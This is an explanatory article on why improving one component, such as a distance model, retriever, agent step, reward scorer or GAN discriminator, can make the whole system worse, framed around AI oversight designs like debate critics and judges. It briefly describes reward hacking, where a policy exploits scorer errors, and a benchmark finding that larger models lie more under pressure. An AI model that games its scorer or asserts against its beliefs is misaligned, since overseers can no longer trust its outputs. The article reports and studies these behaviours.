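# When a more truthful component makes a whole learning system worse

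## What it means for a better part to make the whole worse

Many AI systems consist of several models that supply one another with data or scores, and improving one model can make the whole system worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found an example in the kind of vision software a self-driving car might use. They improved the model that infers distance from a pair of camera images, cutting its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The car detector that takes those distances as input got worse, even after they retrained it. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding cars in the right place, fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

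The distance model and the car detector are components, which are parts of a system that produce outputs, scores or data for other parts to use. A component score measures how well a component does its own task when tested alone. For the distance model, this is the error of 1.28 or 1.21. The system outcome is the quality of what people finally use, which here is the detection of cars. When the final product is a trained model that answers questions, researchers usually measure the outcome against ground truth, which means correct answers known independently of any component.

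The gap between a component's score and the whole system's outcome matters for AI safety because many proposals for supervising AI combine several overseers, such as a model that finds flaws and a model that judges. A natural way to improve such a design is to make each overseer more truthful, but this may not improve the system's outcome.

### Accurate, calibrated, honest

A component is truthful if its reports match the facts it exists to report, which can mean several things. It is accurate if its reports are usually correct. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so that about seven in ten of its "70%" claims hold. It is honest if it asserts only what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of machine truthfulness, defines honest systems this way and lists good calibration as one mark of "broad" truthfulness. It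 recommends a narrower standard, which is that systems avoid stating falsehoods.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently under neutral questioning. The model is then asked about the same matter in a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches ground truth, and honesty measures whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise distinguishes dishonesty, which is asserting something contrary to an internal belief, from incompetence, which is failing to form accurate beliefs.

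None of these properties guarantees that a component is useful to the others. Accuracy is an average over many errors, and another component may be affected by only some of them. Wu and colleagues think their car detector got worse, for example, because the new distance model was better on nearby objects but somewhat worse on distant ones, and most cars are far away.

A verifier, a program or model that checks whether answers are correct, can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone pick a good answer. This happens, for example, when 50 out of 100 answers are right and the verifier gives every one of them a 50% probability of being right.

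An honest component can still be mistaken, and it can also say nothing. The narrow standard in *Truthful AI* almost never requires a system to volunteer information. A debate critic, a model that argues against another model's answer before a judge, could therefore meet the standard by never objecting, and the judge would learn nothing from it.

### The training loop

In the car example, information flows one way, from distances to detections, but in a training loop one component's output determines how another component learns. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, without correct actions to copy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within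 two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches more or less at random. Over many rounds its rule for choosing actions, called the policy, shifts towards the actions that bring more reward, and it ends up turning the heater on when the room is cold.

When the policy is a language model, the action is a whole answer to a prompt, and there is no thermometer to read. Something has to score the answer. It may be a verifier, or a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences between answers, or a judge, meaning whatever model or person gives the verdict that sets the reward. The policy then changes by a gradient update, which *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, writes as

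θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, J(θ) for its expected reward, and α for the step size. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which small changes to θ raise expected reward fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training program estimates it from sampled answers. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, an answer y to a prompt x contributes r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) to the estimate, where r is the reward and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. The second factor, ∇log π(y|x), points towards making the answer more likely. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training models to act as judges, describes the reward as a weight on this factor.

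Trainers commonly subtract a baseline from the reward first, such as the average reward for that prompt. Suppose the policy produces four answers and the scorer gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so two answers get a weight of +0.5 and two get −0.5, and the policy moves towards the good ones. If all four answers are wrong and the scorer correctly gives each of them 0, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing. The policy learns from differences in reward. These differences, or more generally the gradients used to improve a component, are called the learning signal. A related problem occurs in generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator that is too good at telling generated images from real ones can leave the generator with almost no learning signal.

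Scorers also make mistakes, and a policy under training will drift towards answers that the scorer overrates. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task. Partly for this reason, trainers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. The standard objective in Lambert's account is expected reward minus β times a measure of that distance, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

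A frozen component stays fixed while others learn, and a co-trained component learns alongside them. The policy optimizes a fixed objective when its scorer is frozen, but a co-trained scorer changes that objective between steps. A co-trained scorer that is excellent now also shapes the policy it will have to score later.

### Fixing a part, retraining the rest, adding a part

People who ask whether a better component helps may mean the effect of improving one part and changing nothing else, the effect of that improvement after the other parts have retrained around it, or the effect of adding a new part. These effects can differ for the same system.

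A small example shows the difference between the first two. The true value of a quantity is 10. An upstream component always estimates it 3 too high, and a downstream component, tuned on those estimates, subtracts 3. An engineer then fixes the upstream component.

| Situation | Upstream estimate | Downstream correction | Final output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 13 | −3 | 10 | 0 |
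| Upstream repaired, downstream frozen | 10 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| Upstream repaired, downstream retrained | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the upstream bias is b and the downstream correction is c, the system's error is b − c. While c stays at 3, a half-hearted repair that brings b down to 1 costs the system 2, and a perfect repair costs it 3. (Economists have a general result of this type, the theorem of the second best: if one distortion has to stay, removing another can do harm.)

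This happens in real systems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) describes the common temptation to adapt a model to a slightly different problem by training a small correction on top of it, then another correction on top of that. The stack can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the system worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested repairs to single components of software that captions photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another composed sentences from them, and a third picked the best sentence. When human workers corrected only the words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions went from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but even a lack of improvement is informative. The researchers found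 that the sentence-writing component often failed to form sensible sentences from the corrected words, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office".

More recent systems that chain several calls to a language model show the same effect more sharply. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which some stages saw only what the previous stage passed on, not the original problem. In pipelines with one such lossy hand-off, they gave the original problem back to the stage before the hand-off. On a set of mathematics problems, all seven models they tested did worse with this repair than with none. Giving the problem to the stage after the hand-off worked better in every case.

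The part that stays the same may also be a person. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that someone who works with an AI adviser learns when to trust it. An update can make the adviser more accurate overall but wrong in cases where the person has learned to trust it, and the team then makes worse decisions.

Retraining fixes the toy example. A downstream component that learns its correction from data will learn the average gap between estimate and truth, which is now 0. More generally, because the repair only shifted the estimate, the downstream component could add 3 back and produce the same output as before, so with enough data and the right training objective, retraining should not leave it worse than it started. Errors that cancel therefore cannot explain what happened to the car detector, which Wu and colleagues retrained.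 They call a case like theirs a self-defeating improvement, when the upstream model scores better on its own test but at least one downstream model scores worse on its own test, even after being retrained with the same learning method.

A better component makes the whole system worse only if something else also goes wrong. The improved output may lack information that the old output carried, or the downstream component may be too simple, or have too few examples, to use it. Training loops can also fail in ways that one-way pipelines cannot. A more accurate scorer may reward the policy for something other than the system outcome, or may shrink the learning signal. In those cases, more training does not fix the problem and may even cause the harm.

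When a part is added rather than improved, the comparison is with the system that lacks it. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, built agents from every combination of five common add-ons, namely planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require several steps of research, a small model scored 0.233 on a 0-to-1 measure of answer quality with tool use alone, and 0.177 with all five add-ons. The gap was smaller in a larger model of the same family and disappeared in Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of this interference may be a weakness of small models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 configurations. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on a financial task that divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning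 where each step depends on the last.

Neither of these studies trained anything or made an existing part more truthful. In discussions of debate, it is easy to confuse adding a part with improving one, because one experiment may compare training with and without a critic, while another may compare a strong critic with a weak one. A finding that adding a critic helps is weak evidence that a more honest critic would help further.

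### The presumption in favour of better parts

Better parts usually make better systems, and Wu and colleagues say this about upstream improvements in general. In the captioning study, the share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 86.9% when workers repaired all three components. Correcting only the words for objects raised it to 69.1%.

Even the toy example favours repair once it is made slightly more realistic. If the upstream estimates scatter randomly around their bias with variance σ², the system's average squared error is (b − c)² + σ². With b and c both at 3 and a variance of 16, the error is 16. A repair that removes the bias and cuts the variance to 4 lowers the error to 9 + 4 = 13 with the downstream component frozen, and to 4 after retraining. The frozen system gets worse only if the estimates varied fairly little to begin with. If the variance had gone from 4 to 1, the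 error would have risen from 4 to 10 before retraining, then dropped to 1.

Engineers rely on this presumption, with good results. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) build a system from several language models by choosing, for each slot, the model that does that job best. This raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model throughout. The procedure is guaranteed to work if the system's performance rises with the performance of each part, the ranking of candidates for one slot does not depend on which models fill the others, and a better choice in one slot never makes another part perform worse. They concede that the last two conditions do not always hold in practice, and their score for each slot includes a weighted share of the whole system's result.

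The requirement that improving one part must not damage another is hardest to meet in a training loop, because the policy learns from the scorer's output. But a failure to meet it is not a reason to prefer worse components in general. Wu and colleagues also gave their car detector perfect distances, and its average precision rose to 68.06, far above its results with either of the real distance models. Accurate distances did help, even though the particular reduction in distance error from 1.28 to 1.21 made the detector worse at finding cars.

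## Pipelines of models: fixing one model's errors

The distance model and the car detector form a very small system, but large systems can contain thousands of connected models. Wu and colleagues describe such a system as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a model and an arrow from model v to model w means that w takes v's output as input. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows returns to its starting point, so a downstream model has no effect on the models upstream of it. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of graph for systems of language models, and even a single round of debate between several models fits it.

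Engineers often train the models in such a graph separately. A cloud provider may own one of them, another may need an update every few hours, and an upstream model may have hundreds of downstream users with different needs. Each model v therefore has its own training data and its own test loss ℓ_v, where lower is better. In these terms, replacing v with a new version v′ is a self-defeating improvement if

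ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w) for some downstream model w.

Here w′ is w after retraining on the outputs of v′.

### Why retraining may not repair the damage

Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts. Write R(w, v) for the expected loss of w when v supplies its input, and R* for the lowest loss that any model could reach on the task. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for v's outputs, and let w_H be the best one of the type the engineers train, such as a linear classifier. Then

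R(w, v) − R* = [R(w†, v) − R*] + [R(w_H, v) − R(w†, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w_H, v)]

The brackets are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel. So if the downstream model gets worse, at least one bracket has grown.

Upstream error is the loss that remains even with an ideal downstream model, because v's output lacks something the task needs. It can grow when the upstream test penalizes the wrong mistakes or concentrates on the wrong cases. Suppose v learns to tell cats from dogs, and w uses v's internal description of each image to tell dog breeds apart. A new v might separate cats from dogs better by giving all dogs nearly the same description, and retraining w would not recover the breeds. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some training techniques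 made image classifiers more accurate on their own test but less useful for other recognition tasks.

Upstream error cannot grow if an ideal downstream model could compute the upstream model's old output from its new one, as it could when the fix only removes a constant bias. The other two errors can still grow in that case.

Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple. In a synthetic example, v predicts a position in the plane for each data point, and w has to separate two classes of points with a straight line. The improved v′ places the points closer to their true positions, but the true positions need a curved boundary. A straight line separated the old, less accurate positions better, so w′ makes more mistakes.

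Estimation error comes from limited data and imperfect training. In another synthetic example, w can draw quadratic curves, and a good enough curve exists both before and after the upgrade. But the curve that suits the improved positions is more complex, and w′ has only six labelled examples to learn it from.

One of these parts can fall while another rises. If upstream error falls by 1 point and approximation error rises by 3, the system's error rises by 2 points, even though the upstream model now supplies more useful information.

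When w has two upstream models, u and v, Wu and colleagues divide upstream error again. Part of it is a compatibility error, the loss from pairing u with the actual v instead of the best possible model to pair with u. Upgrading u can change which model that would be. Suppose three of ten images contain a car. Detector v flags those three and two others, getting 8 of 10 right. Detector u flags the same three and three different others, getting 7 right. A downstream rule that requires both detectors to agree gets all ten right. Replacing u with a copy of v raises the upstream score from 7 to 8, but the downstream model then receives the same output twice and can get at most 8 right.

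One of Wu and colleagues' own illustrations works like this. In the other, u and v make opposite errors, and w uses the pattern of errors to classify every point correctly. Repairing u completely removes the pattern. (This requires u to have a different task from w, since otherwise w could simply copy the perfect u.)

### The driving experiment

The more realistic test used KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes. The upstream model compares images from a left and a right camera and predicts each pixel's disparity, how far that point shifts between the two images. Depth equals a camera constant C divided by disparity, so nearby points shift a lot and distant ones only a little. A fixed program converts the disparities into a cloud of points in space, and other models use the cloud and the images to find cars and pedestrians.

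The researchers trained the old upstream model to minimize errors in depth and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. When they scored both on disparity, the new model did better. A small disparity error δ at depth Z produces a depth error of about Z²δ/C, so the same disparity error causes 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore pushes a model to get distant points right, while training on disparity lets it sacrifice some of that accuracy for gains nearby.

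Wu and colleagues then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each model's output. The table shows their average precision with the old and new upstream models, measured on 3D boxes and on a view from above.

| Objects in the detector's training data | Detector | 3D boxes, old → new | View from above, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 |
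| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 |
| All pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 |
| All pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 30.53 → 34.20 | 34.09 → 38.83 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 → 46.14 | 51.84 → 53.99 |

Car detection fell by about one point on every measure. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to upstream error caused by the new model's weakness at long range. Whether the new model is an upgrade depends on how the upstream models are scored. If the researchers had scored them on depth, the old one might have stayed ahead.

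The pedestrian result is more surprising. Point-RCNN lost about seven points even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model is more accurate. Wu and colleagues think distant pedestrians in the training data caused the drop, because the new model's noisier point clouds for them made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from training, the new model beat the old one on all four measures.

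That repair was more convincing for Frustum PointNet than for Point-RCNN. Frustum PointNet scored 46.14 on 3D boxes, above its original 43.02. Point-RCNN scored 34.20, about the same as with the old upstream model and all the pedestrians (34.42). With the old upstream model, removing the distant pedestrians had lowered Point-RCNN's score by almost four points, perhaps because it had fewer examples to learn from.

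Wu and colleagues suggest several remedies but leave testing them to future work. Engineers could standardize a model's outputs, for example by calibrating its probabilities, so that an upgrade changes the downstream inputs less. They could train downstream models to tolerate changes in their inputs, or build tools that identify which error term has grown. They could also send the downstream learning signal back to the upstream model, although several downstream tasks may require conflicting changes to it.

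The decomposition applies to any one-way chain, but the driving experiment tests only one upgrade in one system. The setting also leaves out much of what happens in training loops, such as a policy learning to exploit its scorer's mistakes. Engineers train the models one after another on fixed data, and no model learns to influence another.

### Retrievers that find better passages

The most common pipeline of language models today is retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, a reranker sometimes reorders them, and a language model called the generator uses them to write an answer. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built such a system over 947 documents on AI policy. They fine-tuned the retriever, which raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.642 to as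 much as 0.748. This score is 1 when the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 0.5 when it is second, and so on, averaged over questions. But answer accuracy on 300 questions fell from 0.605 to 0.580. With a generator fine-tuned on human preferences, accuracy fell from 0.601 to 0.559.

This looks like the driving result, and for much the same reason. The generator received the top 20 passages, and the share of relevant passages in the top 20 fell from 0.585 to about 0.5 or less after fine-tuning. The retriever had become better at putting relevant passages at the top of its list but, apparently, worse at supplying what the generator used. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers chose which passages to label from the original retriever's results, which favoured that retriever. The drop from 0.605 to 0.580 also amounts to only seven or eight questions, and the researchers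 report no significance test.

Better retrievers can also make worse mistakes, because the irrelevant passages they return tend to look a lot like answers. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question with an irrelevant passage and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain an answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model fails to abstain. Irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers were more distracting, and adding a reranker raised the average effect among the top five positions.

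A better retriever should also return fewer irrelevant passages, so the net effect could go either way, though it is often positive. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a test on documents that mix text and tables, the score for getting the right number rose from 0.251 with a basic keyword retriever to 0.282 with a better one and 0.350 with perfect retrieval. In *Reproducing LightMem* (2026), a study of memory for language models, the retriever that found the most relevant material also led to the most accurate answers. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, found that neither a better retriever nor a fine-tuned reranker improved the answers of a medical assistant that runs on a phone. The assistant's small generator made poor use of the passages it received.

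Retraining helps more when it targets the new kind of error. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned generators on deliberately distracting passages and raised answer accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary retrieved passages. Training the retriever and generator together does not always improve answers. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) reports that VRAG, an existing joint method, produced a better retriever but worse answers than standard training on two datasets. The paper's new method improved both.

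### Correcting one step of an agent

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports the most carefully tested case in language-model agents. Its customer-service agent calls a language model for each of four steps: rewriting the customer's request, planning, choosing a tool (the "router" step) and writing a reply. A judge model scores how serious each step's errors are, and a failure index combines the scores (lower is better). The index averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong.

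Yoon and Kim replaced each step's output in turn with a stronger model's and found that the router contributed most to failure. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt. On 111 new tasks with GPT-4o mini, the failure index rose by 0.243 from a baseline of 3.687 (p = 0.036 after correcting for multiple comparisons). It rose by 0.683 with Qwen3-32b and barely changed with Llama 4 Scout. Adding corrections to the request-rewriting step instead lowered the index for all three models, though the decrease for GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.086).

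Yoon and Kim's explanation is that later steps adapt to the router's usual errors, so correcting those errors disrupts them. Their evidence is weak because they measure adaptation by whether the router itself does better with cleaner inputs, which does little to show whether the reply-writing step depends on the router's mistakes. Replacing the router's output with the correct action lowered the index by 2.007 for GPT-4o mini, so correct routing did not disrupt the reply-writing step. A simpler explanation is that the five examples, all of serious mistakes in choosing tools, made the router choose worse. If so, the attempted repair did not improve the router, and this is not a case of a better component making the system worse. Giving the router a stronger model made almost no difference.

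Fine-tuning several agents one at a time creates a related problem. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take turns adding to a shared transcript. Updating one agent changes the transcripts that the others see, but trainers may keep using old transcripts to save computation. The paper proves a lower bound on how much a round of updates improves the team, and the bound subtracts a penalty for these shifts. If each of n agents changes by the same amount, the penalty is proportional to n when trainers collect fresh transcripts after every update, and to n + n(n−1)/2 when they reuse the old ones, a ratio of 4 to 10 for four agents. These are worst-case penalties, but in experiments the method with fresh transcripts and limits on each update beat the alternatives by 7.1% on average.

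*Optimas* (2025) instead changes how a component's improvement is measured. It trains a separate reward function for each component, designed so that raising the component's own reward also raises the whole system's reward, and keeps adjusting these functions as the system changes.

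## Generative adversarial networks: a discriminator that is too accurate

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, so, unlike in a pipeline, each network's progress changes what the other has to learn. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is a real one from the training set. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. The generator receives no real images and learns about them only through the discriminator, yet a discriminator that is too accurate can make the generator worse.

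### What an ideal discriminator reports

Write D(x) for the discriminator's output on an image x, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. The two networks compete over one value function:

L(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise L and the generator to lower it.

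Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, derives the best discriminator for a fixed generator. Let p_r(x) and p_g(x) be the probability densities of x among real and generated images. The contribution of x to L is p_r log D + p_g log(1 − D). Setting its derivative, p_r/D − p_g/(1 − D), to zero gives

D*(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the ideal discriminator's output, D*, is 0.75. When the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated images, 0.75 is also the probability that the image is real. The ideal discriminator is therefore perfectly calibrated, and no other discriminator can be more accurate.

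To see what the generator then learns from, put D* back into L. Let m = (p_r + p_g)/2, so that D* = p_r/(2m). The first term becomes the average of log(p_r/m) over real images, minus log 2. That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p_r‖m), a measure of how much p_r differs from m. The second term works the same way, so

L(D*, G) = KL(p_r‖m) + KL(p_g‖m) − 2 log 2 = 2 JSD(p_r, p_g) − 2 log 2

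JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0, when the distributions match, to log 2, about 0.693. In theory, one could train the discriminator until it is optimal, adjust the generator slightly to lower the divergence, and repeat.

Minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence fails when the distributions of real and generated images do not overlap. Wherever p_r is positive, p_g is zero, so their average m is p_r/2 and log(p_r/m) = log 2. The same holds for generated images, so the divergence is log 2 whether the two distributions are far apart or almost touching. Moving the generated images slightly closer does not change the divergence, so the gradient is zero.

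Image generators are usually in this situation. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can fill only a thin sheet in the space of 4,096-pixel images, and real images also occupy a thin region of that space. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any area, just as two curves drawn at random in a plane meet only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists and the divergence is log 2, even if the generated images look excellent.

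### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Real discriminators are only close to perfect, and Arjovsky and Bottou prove a theorem for that case too. Suppose D differs from a perfect D* by less than ε, counting both its output and its slope (how fast the output changes as the image changes). Suppose also that M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters θ. Then

‖∇θ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]‖ < M ε/(1 − ε)

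The left side is the size of the generator's gradient. It is below about 0.11M when ε is 0.1, and below about 0.001M when ε is 0.001. As the discriminator approaches perfection, the gradient that the generator learns from goes to zero.

The generator learns how to change its images from the slope of the discriminator's output. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 on every generated image. Since 0 is the lowest possible probability, a smooth discriminator must have zero slope at those images. It correctly classifies them as fake, but its gradient doesn't show which small changes would make them more realistic.

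Arjovsky and Bottou tested this with a DCGAN, a standard GAN for images. They trained it for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and froze the generator at each stage. They then trained a discriminator from scratch against each frozen generator and measured the gradient that the generator would receive. The discriminators sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and they easily told real images from generated ones even after 25 epochs, when the generator's images were good. The gradients shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

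This experiment improves the discriminator while the generator stays fixed, and it measures the generator's gradients rather than the final images. Some optimizers rescale small gradients, which could offset part of the drop, but rescaling also amplifies any noise.

### A stronger gradient, and a noisier one

To remedy this, the original GAN paper already suggested having the generator minimize −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Both losses push D up on generated images, but with different strength. A discriminator typically computes an unbounded score and converts it into the probability D. A small change in that score changes the original loss in proportion to D and the alternative loss in proportion to 1 − D. If D is 0.01, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99, so the alternative loss gives the generator a strong signal even when the discriminator easily identifies generated images.

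The new loss has a different weakness. Its gradient involves the discriminator's slope divided by the discriminator's output, and both are tiny when the discriminator is nearly perfect. If the slope is 0.001, changing the output from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the ratio from 1 to 10. Arjovsky and Bottou model the errors in slope and output as independent random noise. They prove that each coordinate of the generator's update then follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance, so the updates are erratic and carry no useful direction.

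They conceded that independence was too strong an assumption, so they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with this loss. The gradients grew rapidly and became noisier as the discriminator trained, except when the GAN had already converged. Updating the generator with these gradients made the images markedly worse. This is more direct evidence that a better discriminator can harm the system's outcome, because it concerns the images themselves.

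Goodfellow argues against dealing with vanishing gradients by holding the discriminator back, for instance by training it less. In his view, GANs work because the discriminator estimates the ratio of p_r to p_g, and the estimate is correct only when the discriminator is optimal. He recommends changing the game so that the gradient no longer vanishes, while keeping the discriminator as strong as possible.

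When gradients are too large, he recommends training the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 on real images. The ideal output becomes 0.9 p_r/(p_r + p_g), which is slightly miscalibrated but ranks images in the same order. He acknowledges that giving the discriminator several training steps for each generator step usually brings no clear improvement, although his argument suggests it should. The −log D loss is his main example of changing the game, and given Arjovsky and Bottou's results, it is only a partial success.

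### The Wasserstein remedy

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) made a larger change to the training objective by replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves.

In their example, the real data lie along a vertical line at horizontal position 0 and the generated data along a parallel line at position θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, where it drops to 0. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so moving the generated line from 2 to 1.9 lowers the distance by 0.1.

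A discriminator can compute this distance if it outputs an unrestricted score f(x) instead of a probability:

W(p_r, p_g) = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The maximum is taken only over functions whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. For the parallel lines with θ above 0, one best choice is f = −(horizontal position). It averages 0 on real data and −θ on generated data, a difference of θ. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so the generator is pushed towards the real data equally strongly at any distance.

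Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an optimal Wasserstein discriminator gives the generator the exact gradient of the Wasserstein distance. They conclude that developers can and should train it until it is optimal. When they trained both kinds of discriminator to separate two bell curves, the ordinary one flattened and gave almost no gradient, while the Wasserstein one became nearly a straight line with a useful slope throughout. The Wasserstein discriminator no longer estimates whether an image is real, and getting better at its new task makes the learning signal more reliable.

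The method is hard to carry out. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by clipping every weight of the network to between −0.01 and 0.01. They call this a "clearly terrible way" to do it, partly because clipping too tightly can make gradients vanish again. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the slope. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) points out that developers can rarely train the discriminator to convergence, and that doing so would overfit it to the training images.

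### When both networks move at once

Even a strong, accurate gradient can lead the generator in circles, because the discriminator changes while the generator follows it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, isolate this problem in the Dirac-GAN, which has one parameter per network. All real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs θ, so it is perfect when θ = 0. The discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a high score marks the point as generated. With step size h, the updates are

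θ ← θ − h f′(ψθ) ψ

ψ ← ψ + h f′(ψθ) θ

The function f depends on the GAN's loss. The simplest choice is f(t) = t, so f′ = 1. The runs in the table start from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with h = 0.5. In the simultaneous version, both updates use the old values. In the alternating version, the discriminator's update uses the generator's new value. The last column adds a penalty that pulls ψ towards 0.

| Step | Simultaneous (θ, ψ) | Alternating (θ, ψ) | Simultaneous with penalty (θ, ψ) |
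|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25, 1.38 | 0.31, 1.03 | 0.38, 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.44, 1.50 | −0.20, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.56 |
| 5 | −1.19, 1.28 | −0.67, 0.60 | −0.28, 0.28 |
| 6 | −1.83, 0.69 | −0.97, 0.11 | −0.42, 0.00 |
| Distance from (0, 0) at step 6 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

With simultaneous updates, the pair spirals outwards from (0, 0). Each step multiplies the squared distance from that point by 1 + h²f′², which is 1.25 here, so a smaller step size slows the spiral but does not stop it. With alternating updates, the pair orbits (0, 0) without getting closer on average. In both cases, the discriminator is near its steepest when θ reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. When θ is exactly 0, real and generated points get the same score whatever ψ is, so flattening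 the discriminator would not improve its objective.

Extra discriminator training does not help in this example. Mescheder and colleagues calculate when alternating updates become unstable, and for the numbers in the table this happens once the discriminator takes more than 16 steps per generator step. They also show that a Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge here if its discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. The best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, and the discriminator cannot adjust quickly enough. They say that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might solve this, but developers do not usually train that way.

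The penalty does work. It adds −hγψ to the discriminator's update, and with γ = 1, as in the table, the distance from (0, 0) falls to 0.18 after 12 steps. In a full-sized GAN, the corresponding penalty acts on the discriminator's slope at real images, generated images or both. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalizing the slope at either kind of image makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

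The penalty pulls the discriminator towards the correct final answer, because D* is 1/2 everywhere, and therefore flat, once the generator is perfect. The penalty could be called a weakening of the discriminator, since it stops it from separating real and generated data as sharply as it could, but the proof also requires a discriminator strong enough to detect any departure from the real data.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents R3GAN, which relies on these penalties. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages the generator from leaving out whole categories of images. Huang and colleagues prove that training with this loss does not always converge without a penalty, but does converge with one when it starts near the solution. On a test with 1,000 categories, their loss with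 penalties on both real and generated images covered all 1,000, while a classic GAN loss with the same penalties covered 693. With a penalty on real images alone, training collapsed under either loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that a powerful discriminator can satisfy that penalty while behaving badly on generated images.

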